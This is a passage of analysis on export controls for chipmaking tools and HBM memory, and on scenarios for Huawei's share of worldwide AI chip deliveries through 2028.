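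The controls on chipmaking tools are likely to outlast those on HBM and finished chips, because the tools have the fewest suppliers and their substitutes take the longest to develop. The HBM controls are probably the most exposed to the cycle over the next few years. Their effectiveness depends on CXMT's yields and investment, and the current shortage is helping to fund improvements in both. The largest new Korean and American memory fabs will also open just as CXMT's HBM could become good enough to matter.

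The effect on China's relative position also depends on how fast chip deliveries grow elsewhere. Suppose Huawei meets its 2026 target and then doubles its output every year. If worldwide deliveries grow 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's share falls from 2% in 2026 to 1.3% in 2028, even though it makes four times as many chips. If a bust instead holds worldwide deliveries at their 2026 level of 32 million, Huawei's share rises to 8% in 2028.
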